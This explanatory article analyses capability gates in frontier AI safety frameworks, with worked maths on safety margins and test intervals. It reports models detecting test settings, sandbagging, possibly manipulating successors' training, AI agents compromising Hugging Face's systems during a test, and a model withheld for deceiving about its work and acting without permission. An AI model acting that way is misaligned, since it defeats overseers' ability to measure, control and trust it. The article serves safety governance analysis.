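# Capability gates in AI development and how rapid capability jumps can bypass them

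## What a capability gate is and how a model can get past one

A capability gate is a point in an AI model's development where the developer tests the model, compares the results with a threshold it chose beforehand, and continues only if stated conditions are met. The tests look for dangerous abilities, such as helping a person with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, attacking well-defended computer systems, or doing the work of AI researchers. Work continues as before if the model falls below the threshold. If the model reaches it, the developer needs safeguards (tighter security around the model, monitoring of its use, and filters on its answers) and has to stop if they are not ready.

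A capability gate depends on a test catching the ability before anyone can misuse it, which is easiest when models improve in small, regular steps. A capability jump is a gain between two successive tests that is much larger than the earlier trend predicts. It can take a model from well below the threshold to well above it with no test in between.

### From the training run to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the making of a general-purpose model into stages. After collecting and cleaning the data, the developer starts the main training run, called pre-training, and feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. Engineers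 can save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at any moment of the run.

In post-training, which comes next, the developer trains the model further on selected examples and uses reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The developer usually alternates between training and testing until it is satisfied with the results. Engineers then connect the model to other software, such as a web browser or a tool for running code, which can also add to its capabilities. During internal deployment, the developer uses the model for practical work within the company. External deployment makes the model available to people outside through an app, a programming interface or downloadable weights. Updates continue after that, and in practice the stages overlap.

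A developer can set a gate at any point in this sequence. Before the main training run there is no model to test, so the developer can only judge a forecast. During the run it can test checkpoints, and after post-training it can test something close to the finished product. It can also set separate gates before internal and external deployment, and repeat the tests after release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the published policies of twelve companies. Nine of the policies include conditions for halting deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development.

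Where a developer places the gate matters more than it used to. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer, and less from making models bigger. A developer that decides when to test based only on the size of the main training run will miss much of this progress.

### The five parts of a gate

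Every gate has a measurement, a threshold, a time for testing, an action that the result triggers, and a person who decides. Anthropic (2023) gave an early example in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, where one gate concerned a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. The company would measure success on a list of such tasks and set the threshold at 50%. It would test every three months and after every fourfold rise in effective compute (a measure of training effort that counts better methods as well as more computation). If a model reached the threshold and the required security was not ready, training would pause. The policy was vaguest about who would decide. A Responsible Scaling Officer oversaw the policy, the board approved changes to it, and the chief executive and the head of information security would meet if a model turned out to have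 already passed the threshold.

A capability gate may not work at all if one part is missing. For example, a precise threshold achieves little if nobody has the authority to act on it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks of five large developers sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and clear decision authority.

Because developers test models only occasionally, they often set two thresholds. The capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. The alert threshold is lower, so that a model reaches it first and the developer has time to act. The gap between the two is the safety margin, which many companies call a buffer.

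The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares three kinds of threshold in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). If the worry is biological weapons, a model would cross a compute threshold if it was trained with more than a certain amount of computation. It would cross a risk threshold if its release raised the estimated chance of a deadly attack by more than a certain amount, and a capability threshold if it could give a person clear instructions for making a lethal, transmissible pathogen.

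Computation is easy to measure but is a poor proxy for danger, since a small model built with good methods may be hazardous while a large one is harmless. People care more directly about risk. Aviation regulators do set limits on it, such as a maximum probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but they have long accident records and a good understanding of how aircraft fail, both of which AI developers lack. Capability thresholds fall between these two kinds and have become the most common, although they leave out context, such as who has access to an ability, that affects how dangerous it is. Developers can combine the different kinds. The Frontier Model Forum recommends compute thresholds only as a first filter, and Anthropic's 2023 gate similarly used effective compute to determine when staff should test for a capability.

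### Effective compute and elicitation

Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better algorithms, measured as the amount an older method would have needed for the same result. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example of a developer that uses three times the computation and also makes its algorithms three times as efficient, which raises effective compute ninefold.

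To measure effective compute, a developer must define "the same result". Anthropic proposed in 2023 to track something like the model's loss on a test set, which is roughly its average error in predicting text it has not seen. If the older method reaches loss L(C) with computation C, then a new model with loss ℓ has an effective compute of C*, where L(C*) = ℓ. Google estimated in its *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in May 2024, that a sixfold rise in effective compute corresponds to a model about 2 to 2.5 times larger.

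The measure misses some improvements, because a better prompt or a new tool can make a finished model more capable without changing its training loss. Both companies therefore added a calendar interval for retesting. In a later version of its policy, which METR quotes, Anthropic said it did this because it had no metric for this kind of improvement.

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability in a test, through prompting, tools, tuning or more running time. It is needed, for example, when a model has learned to refuse questions about weapons. Such a model may score close to zero on a weapons test and still have the knowledge, and someone who stole the weights could recover it with a little extra training. Testers therefore often work with a version that does not refuse. Anthropic went further in 2023 and counted a model as over the threshold if post-training at less than 1%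 of its total training cost would bring it over.

Nobody can say for certain how much elicitation is enough. OpenAI's policy, in the version METR quotes, treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may later do in real use. A low score shows that the testers did not elicit the ability with the methods and time they had.

### Where the practice came from

Staged approval is much older than AI. Drug regulators allow large trials of a new medicine only after smaller ones, and laboratories handle a pathogen under precautions that match its danger. Anthropic modelled its scheme loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, but acknowledged that its higher levels describe systems no one has built, unlike the highest biosafety levels, which cover existing germs.

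The general idea for AI came from ARC Evals, the group now called METR. It published an outline in September 2023 and had helped Anthropic write its policy, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*. Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December, and Google DeepMind's framework the next May. Laid out by the five parts, the three early designs look like this:

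| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thing measured | Help with catastrophic misuse; autonomous replication | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; autonomy | Autonomy; biosecurity; cybersecurity; machine learning research |
| Threshold | Numbered safety levels, defined one step ahead | Low, medium, high and critical risk | "Critical capability levels" |
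| Moment of testing | Every 4x in effective compute and every 3 months | Before, during and after training, including every rise of more than 2x in effective compute | Aim of every 6x in effective compute and every 3 months of fine-tuning |
| Action triggered | Pause training until the next level's security is ready | No deployment above "medium" and no further development above "high", counting safeguards | Hold deployment or development, or add further protocols such as sharper tests |
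| Person who decides | Officer oversees; board approves policy changes | Company leadership; board can reverse | None named |

Unlike the other two designs, OpenAI's rates each model twice, with and without its safeguards. A model that scored "high" in raw ability could still go to customers if safeguards lowered the rating to "medium".

The pattern spread quickly, at least in public commitments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, but some signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not, according to the list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The frameworks also became a foundation for law in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research institute GovAI. Mascellino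 (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six AI companies had signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

The number of these documents has grown faster than their quality. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve of them and found many commitments too vague to predict what a company would do. A company that adopted every best practice already used by its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median.

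### Five ways past a gate

A model can cross a developer's entire safety margin between two tests. Developers train models in discrete sizes and thorough tests take time, so some training always happens between tests. A model might test below the alert threshold and then, after a fourfold rise in effective compute, test above the capability threshold. Anthropic called this overshooting and guarded against it by making its safety margin wider than the interval between tests. A year later, it conceded that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish that margin, and that its techniques could not predict margins with confidence (Anthropic, 2026, policy updates page).

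A model can also become more capable after it has been tested. Users may find better prompts or engineers may build better tools, neither of which changes the model's weights, or someone may fine-tune the model for a new purpose. In 2023, OpenAI described a hypothetical case in which staff discover a much more effective prompting technique and have to raise their forecast of the next model's hacking ability to "critical".

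Companies use some models internally before those models reach a gate. If the only gate applies to external deployment, a company can use a model for weeks to write code and run experiments before the model passes it. OpenAI's 2023 framework defined deployment as release for external impact, so its ban on deploying a model rated "high" did not by itself stop the company's own engineers from using one. What a model does in that period may be hard to undo. Anthropic now lists the concern that AI systems used heavily inside AI companies could manipulate their successors' training and the evidence about whether those successors are safe.

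The test may underestimate the model's abilities, usually because of weak elicitation. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as taking the best of several answers or prompting the model to reason step by step, though it judged the risk of a large underestimate to be low. A less usual cause is that the model can tell it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

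The company can also move the gate or waive it. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Two weeks later, a new version of its policy replaced that threshold with a more demanding one and dropped the company's commitment to pause. Williams and Freund were critical at first, but came to think that openly revising the policy was better than leaving in place promises the company would not follow.

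A change to a gate can also simply correct a mistake. Anthropic's first policy, for example, provided for new tests where the old ones proved too cautious. The date of a change helps show whether it is a correction, because a company has less reason to loosen a threshold to suit a model if it doesn't yet know the model's score.

Models usually get past gates because of when the developer tested or where it put the gate. This is normally the cause when a model's ability jumps past the safety margin, when it gains ability after its test, or when it goes into internal use early. It also explains most test results that understate a model's ability. People often describe models as "evading" gates, which usually suggests too much intent. Intent is involved when a model deliberately underperforms in a test, which researchers call sandbagging, or when a company relaxes a rule because it has become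 inconvenient. More frequent testing helps with mistimed tests, but it does little against a model that hides its ability or managers who have decided to go ahead.

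## Choosing the threshold and the action it triggers

To set a threshold, a developer starts with the harm it wants to prevent. It traces a path by which a model could lead to that harm, works out the smallest set of capabilities the path requires, turns those capabilities into tests, and decides what to do if a model passes them. Google, for example, analyses the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and sets each of its "critical capability levels" at the minimal set of capabilities a model must have to cause that harm.

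A developer can get the list of abilities wrong in two ways. If the list includes an ability that an attacker doesn't need, a dangerous model that lacks it will test as safe. If the list omits an ability that an attacker needs, the gate will stop models that could not have caused the harm.

### Which harms get a threshold

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives a capability its own thresholds only if the risk meets five conditions. There must be a plausible causal path to the harm. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Staff must be able to build or adopt tests that closely track the danger. The harm must be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021. It must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI decided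 that persuasion did not meet these conditions and removed it from the framework.

A company can choose a much lower bar for severity. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May to explain how the company meets new laws, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. It also covers manipulation, but OpenAI has not yet set any levels for it.

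### One example, from path to action

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI concluded that a model called Astra had reached "Critical", the higher of OpenAI's two thresholds for cyberattacks. The case illustrates all four steps.

The path starts with an attacker who wants to damage a military or industrial network. The network's owners have usually fixed the flaws they know about, so the attacker needs a zero-day, which is a flaw the defenders haven't discovered, and an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. Few people can find zero-days in well-defended systems and write exploits for them. A model that could do both alone would remove that obstacle.

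OpenAI derived two abilities from this path, either of which puts a model at the Critical level. The first is finding zero-days of every severity and writing working exploits for them in many hardened, critical systems without human help. The second is planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. The absence of human help matters most, because a model that needs an expert at every step doesn't relieve the shortage of experts.

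The next step is to turn the abilities into tests. OpenAI first runs automated tests with scores fixed in advance, and its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, can then request slower assessments by human experts. OpenAI notes that some automated tests can show that a model has not reached a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that it has. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. Staff worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so they built a new set from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did far better on these than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days during the test. In expert-led assessments, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying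 computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control.

OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra met the threshold. This still took some judgment, because the threshold refers to "many" hardened systems and the expert work OpenAI described involved one browser and one operating system.

The plan for the last step, the action, was incomplete. At the Critical level, the framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 7 August it determined that Astra might already have reached it, and on 18 August OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the update as planned. The company had to design the safeguards while the model was in development.

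Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused only the Astra activities that fell short of its new security requirements, while training and tests that met them continued. OpenAI had also stopped some training for two weeks after an incident in July, when its AI agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on 3 September, with stronger protections.

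The gate slowed the work, and the company says the delays were costly. But it is safer to specify safeguards one level ahead, because a developer that waits until a model reaches a level has to write them under pressure to resume work, and no one can check the result against an earlier standard.

### What the three companies' rules block

The table compares the rules of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The first five rows give the levels in each domain, and the last three give the conditions on each step of development.

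| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Two levels: significant help for people with basic technical training; replacing scarce top experts in making novel weapons | Two levels, for significant and for severe harm; both include radiological and nuclear weapons | High: helps novices make known threats. Critical: helps experts make novel ones, or does all the engineering or synthesis unaided |
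| Cyberattacks | None | One level: enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe harm | High: automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the finding and exploiting of useful flaws. Critical: as described above |
| Manipulation | None | One exploratory level | None |
| AI research | One level: replaces all research staff, or doubles the rate of progress | Two levels: substantial acceleration; full automation of any research team | High: equals a mid-career engineer for every researcher. Critical: fully automated research |
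| Misaligned models | One level: widely trusted systems that could plausibly carry out sabotage | One lower level: enough stealth and awareness to undermine human control | No levels, only research |
| Further training | No automatic block; promises to delay only in two competitive situations | Adequate security for the weights | High: tighter security. Critical: halt until safeguards exist |
| Internal deployment | No automatic block; publishes an analysis within 30 days if research or sabotage risk rises significantly | Safeguards for high-risk uses, at the research and misalignment levels only | High in cyber: safeguards for large-scale use. Critical: safeguards for any use |
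| External deployment | Keeps existing weapons safeguards; otherwise weighs risks against benefits | Safeguards at every level | Safeguards at High (weapons and cyber) and Critical |

Google DeepMind and OpenAI disagree about when a model becomes dangerous. Google thinks the risk of someone misusing a model's ability to help with weapons or hacking begins when outsiders get access, and considers background checks and access restrictions enough to manage the risk from its own employees. For these abilities, it therefore requires "deployment mitigations", such as monitoring and training the model to refuse, only before external deployment. For abilities in AI research, it also requires them before high-risk internal use, such as letting a model automate research or build the company's security systems. It does not require them for further development in either case.

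Google's security condition does apply during development. For each threshold, Google recommends a level of protection against theft, using a scale from the research organisation RAND. It recommends slightly more than level 2 for the misuse thresholds, level 3 for accelerated AI research and level 4 for fully automated research. The company can also decide that a lower level is adequate, for example because other developers protect similar models no better.

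OpenAI, by contrast, requires safeguards for models at the Critical level during development, whether or not it plans to release them. The Hugging Face incident supports this choice, at least for hacking, because the damage occurred during a test, before any release and without a malicious user. Google's framework would require secure weights for a model that reached the cyber level halfway through training, but until release it would not require limits on what the model itself could do. Google may well apply such limits anyway, since it says it uses safety measures throughout a model's life where appropriate.

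Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For the most serious thresholds, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not steal or misuse the model. But Anthropic does not commit to meeting these recommendations alone, because if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace of AI development.

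Anthropic promises to delay work in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a model past the threshold for automated AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, and Anthropic can't yet match them. Both promises depend on the threshold for AI research. If a model jumped past the threshold for novel biological weapons instead, Anthropic would extend its existing safeguards to more kinds of use and send policymakers advice on detection and response, but it would not have to pause.

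### The threshold for automated AI research

All three companies have a threshold for models that do AI research, because such models could shorten the time to every other threshold. Anthropic defines this threshold in the most detail and considers it met in either of two cases.

In the first case, Anthropic's models would be able to fully replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five.

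The second is a dramatic acceleration. Anthropic would have to see, or expect to see, AI capabilities as a whole improve at double the earlier rate, measured against both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automated research or engineering explains much of the doubling, rather than more staff, more chips or a general rise in productivity, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

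Doubling the rate means making two years of ordinary progress in one. Suppose effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, from the same threefold gains in computation and algorithms as in the earlier example. At double the rate, it would grow about 81-fold (9 × 9) in one year. In general, if effective compute normally grows by a factor of *g* each year, the threshold is growth by a factor of *g*² in one year.

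If the supply of chips still grew only threefold, reaching 81 would require algorithms to become 27 times more efficient in a year. That is three years of ordinary algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3). Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double progress.

Anthropic has changed this definition twice since February 2026 and admits that it has been hard to make precise. The July change dealt with a case where AI help only makes up for a slowdown. Suppose growth would have fallen from ninefold a year to threefold without AI tools, but the tools keep it at ninefold. They have doubled the rate, since one year of ninefold growth equals two years of threefold growth. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the existing trend might just continue, and the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement.

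This describes the danger reasonably well, but it leaves a gap in the gate. If the cause of the slowdown went away, say because more chips became available, progress could speed up sharply without any new advance in the models. The developer would then face an acceleration that its AI tools had already made possible, and it might not have safeguards ready because the gate had not yet required them.

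OpenAI also has two alternative criteria for its Critical level. What it calls the leading indicator is an AI agent that does research better than any human scientist. The lagging indicator is an improvement of one model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Three months at that speed would bring as much progress as fifteen months in 2024, so a developer that relied on the lagging indicator alone would learn very late that it had reached the level. Google's lower level has the same weakness, because a model must already have been used to speed up progress substantially. A model reaches Google's higher level if it could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI as saying that fully autonomous self-improvement "is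 not happening today".

### Precise thresholds and argued cases

A developer can write a threshold as a precise rule, such as a score on a named test, or require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* distinguishes three kinds of argument for a safety case: that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had that ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. After Astra's test results, OpenAI could no longer argue that the model lacked the ability and had to rely on the other two arguments.

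The main advantage of a precise rule is that outsiders can check it. The same study describes how xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft framework with specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. The final framework, published in August, omitted those thresholds. Outsiders could notice this only because the draft had been specific.

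But precise rules go out of date quickly. A test stops being informative once models get everything right, as happened with ExploitBench. A threshold can also be set in the wrong place. In 2024, Anthropic decided that the autonomy level in its first policy did not call for stronger safeguards and made it a trigger for more testing instead. It also stopped fixing its tests in advance, because the most accurate ones changed too often for the board to approve each one. OpenAI faces the same problem on a larger scale. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, it is rewriting a framework that dates largely from 2023, just as its models reach the thresholds.

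Safety cases can adapt to new evidence, but who judges them matters. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and would like independent bodies to decide which arguments are adequate. Competitors' actions can also weaken the arguments. Google may count a release as less risky if another company already offers a similar model with weaker safeguards. OpenAI allows itself to lower its requirements in a similar situation, but only if it says so publicly, the overall risk does not rise meaningfully and its safeguards remain stronger than the other company's. Each decision may be sensible on its own, but standards could fall across the industry if every company reasons this way.

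The December 2025 study, by six researchers at the organisation SaferAI, tried to measure how much the frameworks commit companies to. They drew up 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored twelve frameworks on each, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Two researchers did the first scoring and two others checked it for consistency. They looked only at the framework documents and ignored other publications. The results for the three companies were:

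| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |

The industry was weakest at risk analysis, which includes setting thresholds. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored only 39% in this area. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

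These scores measure how explicit a framework is, and are weak evidence of how safe the company is. A company could set its thresholds far too high and still score well. Meta scored 21%, slightly more than Google DeepMind, because its framework contained more explicit commitments. AI Lab Watch, an assessment that looks at safety work more broadly, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The researchers gave lower scores for phrases such as "we may consider", so a move from fixed rules towards argued cases will tend to lower a company's score. They scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which predates the 2026 rewrite. SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third with 24%.

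The two approaches work best together, with a precise rule for the first response and a safety case for the decision to continue. This is especially true after a capability jump, because a good safety case takes time to write and staff who did not expect the jump will not have one ready. A rule that stops work until the safety case is finished delays the project, whereas a rule that only requires someone to consider the risks lets training continue in the meantime. Google's framework partly follows this combined approach. A model that reaches an alert threshold triggers a closer assessment, and one that reaches a critical level needs a safety case before external deployment.

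### A jump in a domain with no threshold

A jump in an ability that nobody has listed may not trigger anything. Under Google's framework, a model that reaches none of the defined levels counts as an acceptable risk for further development and deployment. Google reasons that such a model should lack the abilities needed for severe harm, but this holds only if the list of dangerous abilities is complete. Google reviews the framework at least once a year, or sooner if it has reason to doubt it, but several generations of models can appear within a year.

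Some domains are missing because they are hard to measure. OpenAI's five conditions exclude any ability it can't yet build good tests for. It keeps a separate list of "research categories", which includes a model deliberately underperforming in tests, copying itself and surviving without human help, and undermining its own safeguards. OpenAI suggests responses for these but sets no levels. This avoids thresholds that nobody can apply, but it also means that OpenAI is most likely to miss a jump in the abilities it understands least.

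Companies also disagree about which abilities should have thresholds. Anthropic's policy has none for cyberattacks, although Free Press Journal reported that the company had found evidence of its own models breaching real systems during tests. Anthropic can still respond to a jump in this ability, but the decision would rest on its judgment at the time. It treats its four thresholds as a minimum for its risk reports, handles some other dangers under separate policies, and says it would strongly consider a pause even where no commitment requires one.

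A partial remedy is to let any unexpectedly large gain trigger a review. Google compares new versions of a model on general benchmarks to decide whether it needs a full assessment, and OpenAI's framework covers updates with unexpectedly large gains. But both reviews lead mainly to tests in the domains already on the list. To find a new danger, the developer also needs open-ended testing, in which experts explore what a model can do without a fixed set of questions. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found no company that committed to using such testing to discover new kinds of risk, and scored every company at 10% or less on this criterion.

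Developers can also require a review of every model at every stage, whatever its scores. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes such a system, in which a model needs a safety review before internal use and another before release. The company also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to Astra, without citing a capability threshold. The newsletter writer thezvi recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. The framework has no levels for either fault, but OpenAI already had tests for both.

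## Setting the safety margin and the time between tests

After choosing a capability threshold, a developer still has to choose the safety margin below it and the time between tests. The longer the time between tests, the wider the margin has to be.

Developers usually state the safety margin as a multiple of effective compute. With a fourfold margin, a model that has just reached the alert threshold would need four times as much effective compute to reach the capability threshold.

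### The margin condition

The safety margin should allow for a model that scores just below the alert threshold. The developer keeps improving it until the next test, which triggers the alert, and only then starts preparing safeguards. Unless the developer stops developing the model, it keeps improving during the preparation, so the margin has to cover growth over both periods.

The safety margin also has to cover more than capability growth during training. Someone may get more out of the model after the test, for example by connecting it to better tools, and the test may have understated the model's ability.

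Effective compute grows by multiplication, so all these factors multiply. Let *g* be the factor by which effective compute grows in a year, *T* the time between tests and *P* the time needed to prepare safeguards, both in years. Let *E* be the factor the model gains after the test without a new main training run, and *U* the factor by which the test understates it. The margin *M* is wide enough if

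*M* ≥ *g*^(*T* + *P*) × *E* × *U*

*E* and *U* are easy to confuse. The gain from a better prompting method belongs in *U* if the method existed on the day of the test but the testers didn't use it, and in *E* if somebody invents it later. A developer that counts the same method in both will set too wide a margin.

A developer can remove *P* from the condition by stopping all further training when a model triggers the alert. Anthropic's first policy relied on this, but the company has since dropped its commitment to pause, so the condition has to include *P* again. Even a pause stops only the developer's own work, and customers can keep finding better ways to use a model already on sale.

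### A worked example

Suppose a developer's effective compute grows ninefold a year, it tests every six months, and it needs two months to prepare safeguards. Over those eight months, effective compute grows by 9^(8/12), or about 4.3 times. A fourfold safety margin would therefore be too small, even without allowing for later gains or error in the test.

Two months is a reasonable guess. In 2026, OpenAI took about four weeks to go from suspecting that Astra was at OpenAI's Critical level to releasing it with stronger protections, and it delayed other work to do so.

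Now suppose that better tools will double the model's effective compute after the test (*E* = 2) and that the test understates effective compute by a factor of 1.5 (*U* = 1.5). The developer needs a margin of about 13 times if it tests every six months, 7.5 times if every three months, and 5.2 times if monthly. Of these three schedules, only monthly testing would fit within a 6-times margin.

The condition also gives the time a margin lasts if growth is the only thing using it up, which is log *M* / log *g* years. The result depends heavily on the growth rate:

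| Yearly growth in effective compute | 4-times margin lasts | 6-times margin lasts | Growth in 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 7.6 months | 9.8 months | 4.3 times |
| 15 times | 6.1 months | 7.9 months | 6.1 times |
| 60 times | 4.1 months | 5.3 months | 15 times |
| 81 times | 3.8 months | 4.9 months | 19 times |

The first and last rows are the ordinary and doubled rates of progress in Anthropic's example for its AI research threshold. The threefold yearly gain in algorithms behind the ordinary rate has some support: *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates for language models, equivalent to gains of roughly three to four times a year. The threefold gain in computation may be low, at least for the recent past. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the computation used for the main training run grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024.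 Combining that growth with a threefold gain in algorithms gives the second row. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, cites Epoch AI's estimate but thinks that growth has since slowed.

The third row uses a much higher figure for algorithms. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an analysis published by the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines how quickly the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls. It ends with a forecast of about 20 times for the next year, with an 80% confidence interval from 2 to 200 times. If computation also grows threefold a year, a 4-times margin would last from under three months to over nine. The forecast concerns developers catching up with a level that others have already reached, which is probably easier than advancing the frontier, so a leading developer should not simply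 adopt it. But a developer that has used 9 in its margin calculation should know how uncertain that number is.

The rate, or at least the best estimate of it, can also change between two tests. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that AISI put the doubling time at 8 months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026. By those estimates, a margin of two doublings shrank from 16 months to about nine and a half. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then beat the faster trend, and AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated break or the start of a new trend.

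### Models that arrive in steps

The calculation so far assumes that effective compute grows smoothly and that the developer can test at any point. If the developer tests only finished models, effective compute increases in steps from one test to the next, and a single step may be larger than the margin.

Suppose each finished model has *J* times the effective compute of the one before, and consider the first model to cross the alert threshold. Its predecessor was somewhere below that threshold, by a factor of anything up to *J*. If the developer did not choose its model sizes with the threshold in mind, every position in that range is about equally likely on a logarithmic scale. The new model ends up past the capability threshold as well if its predecessor was within a factor of *J*/*M* of the alert threshold. When *J* is larger than *M*, the share of steps for which this is true is

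1 − log *M* / log *J*

and when *J* is no larger than *M*, it is zero. For a tenfold step and a 4-times margin, the share is 40%. In other words, in two cases out of five, the first model to trigger the alert would already be past the capability threshold.

| Step between finished models | Share past a 4-times margin | Share past a 6-times margin |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 0% | 0% |
| 6 times | 23% | 0% |
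| 10 times | 40% | 22% |
| 30 times | 59% | 47% |
| 100 times | 70% | 61% |

At ninefold annual growth, a tenfold step takes about a year, so the third row roughly describes a developer that finishes one large model a year. Testing the old model more often doesn't help, because that model hasn't changed. The developer can instead make the steps smaller, widen the margin to at least the size of a step, or test during the training run.

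Later gains and test errors shrink the remaining margin. If *E* and *U* together come to a factor of 2, a 4-times margin is effectively a 2-times margin, and the share for a tenfold step rises from 40% to 70%.

The formula depends on the assumption that the predecessor could be anywhere in the range, but a developer usually knows roughly how far its last model was below the alert threshold. If the distance was a factor of 8, a tenfold step would take the next model only 1.25 times past the threshold, and a 4-times margin would be ample. If the distance was a factor of 1.5, the same step would take it 6.7 times past. It therefore makes sense to use the formula to set the margin years ahead and the measured distance to plan a particular run. Anthropic's May 2025 policy included a rule of this kind. If a model was just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training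 to less than the usual fourfold increase until the next safeguards were in place.

How large the steps are in practice, and whether abilities rise in line with effective compute at all, are separate questions. An ability that appears suddenly can cross the safety margin after only a small increase in effective compute.

### Gains that need no new main training run

So far *E* has been an assumption. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to estimate how large such gains had been. They measured each improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have had to increase training computation to get the same result. If a model trained with computation *C* performs as well with the improvement as it would have if trained with computation *C*′ without it, the gain is *C*′/*C*.

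For example, other researchers trained a second model to judge answers to school mathematics problems. The original model wrote 100 answers to each problem and submitted the one that the judge rated highest. With this method, a model with 6 billion parameters (weights) did better than a model with 175 billion that didn't use it. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much computation to train, so the gain was equivalent to more than 26 times the training computation.

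Some of their other estimates were:

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as share of the original | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to use a calculator, search engine and similar tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
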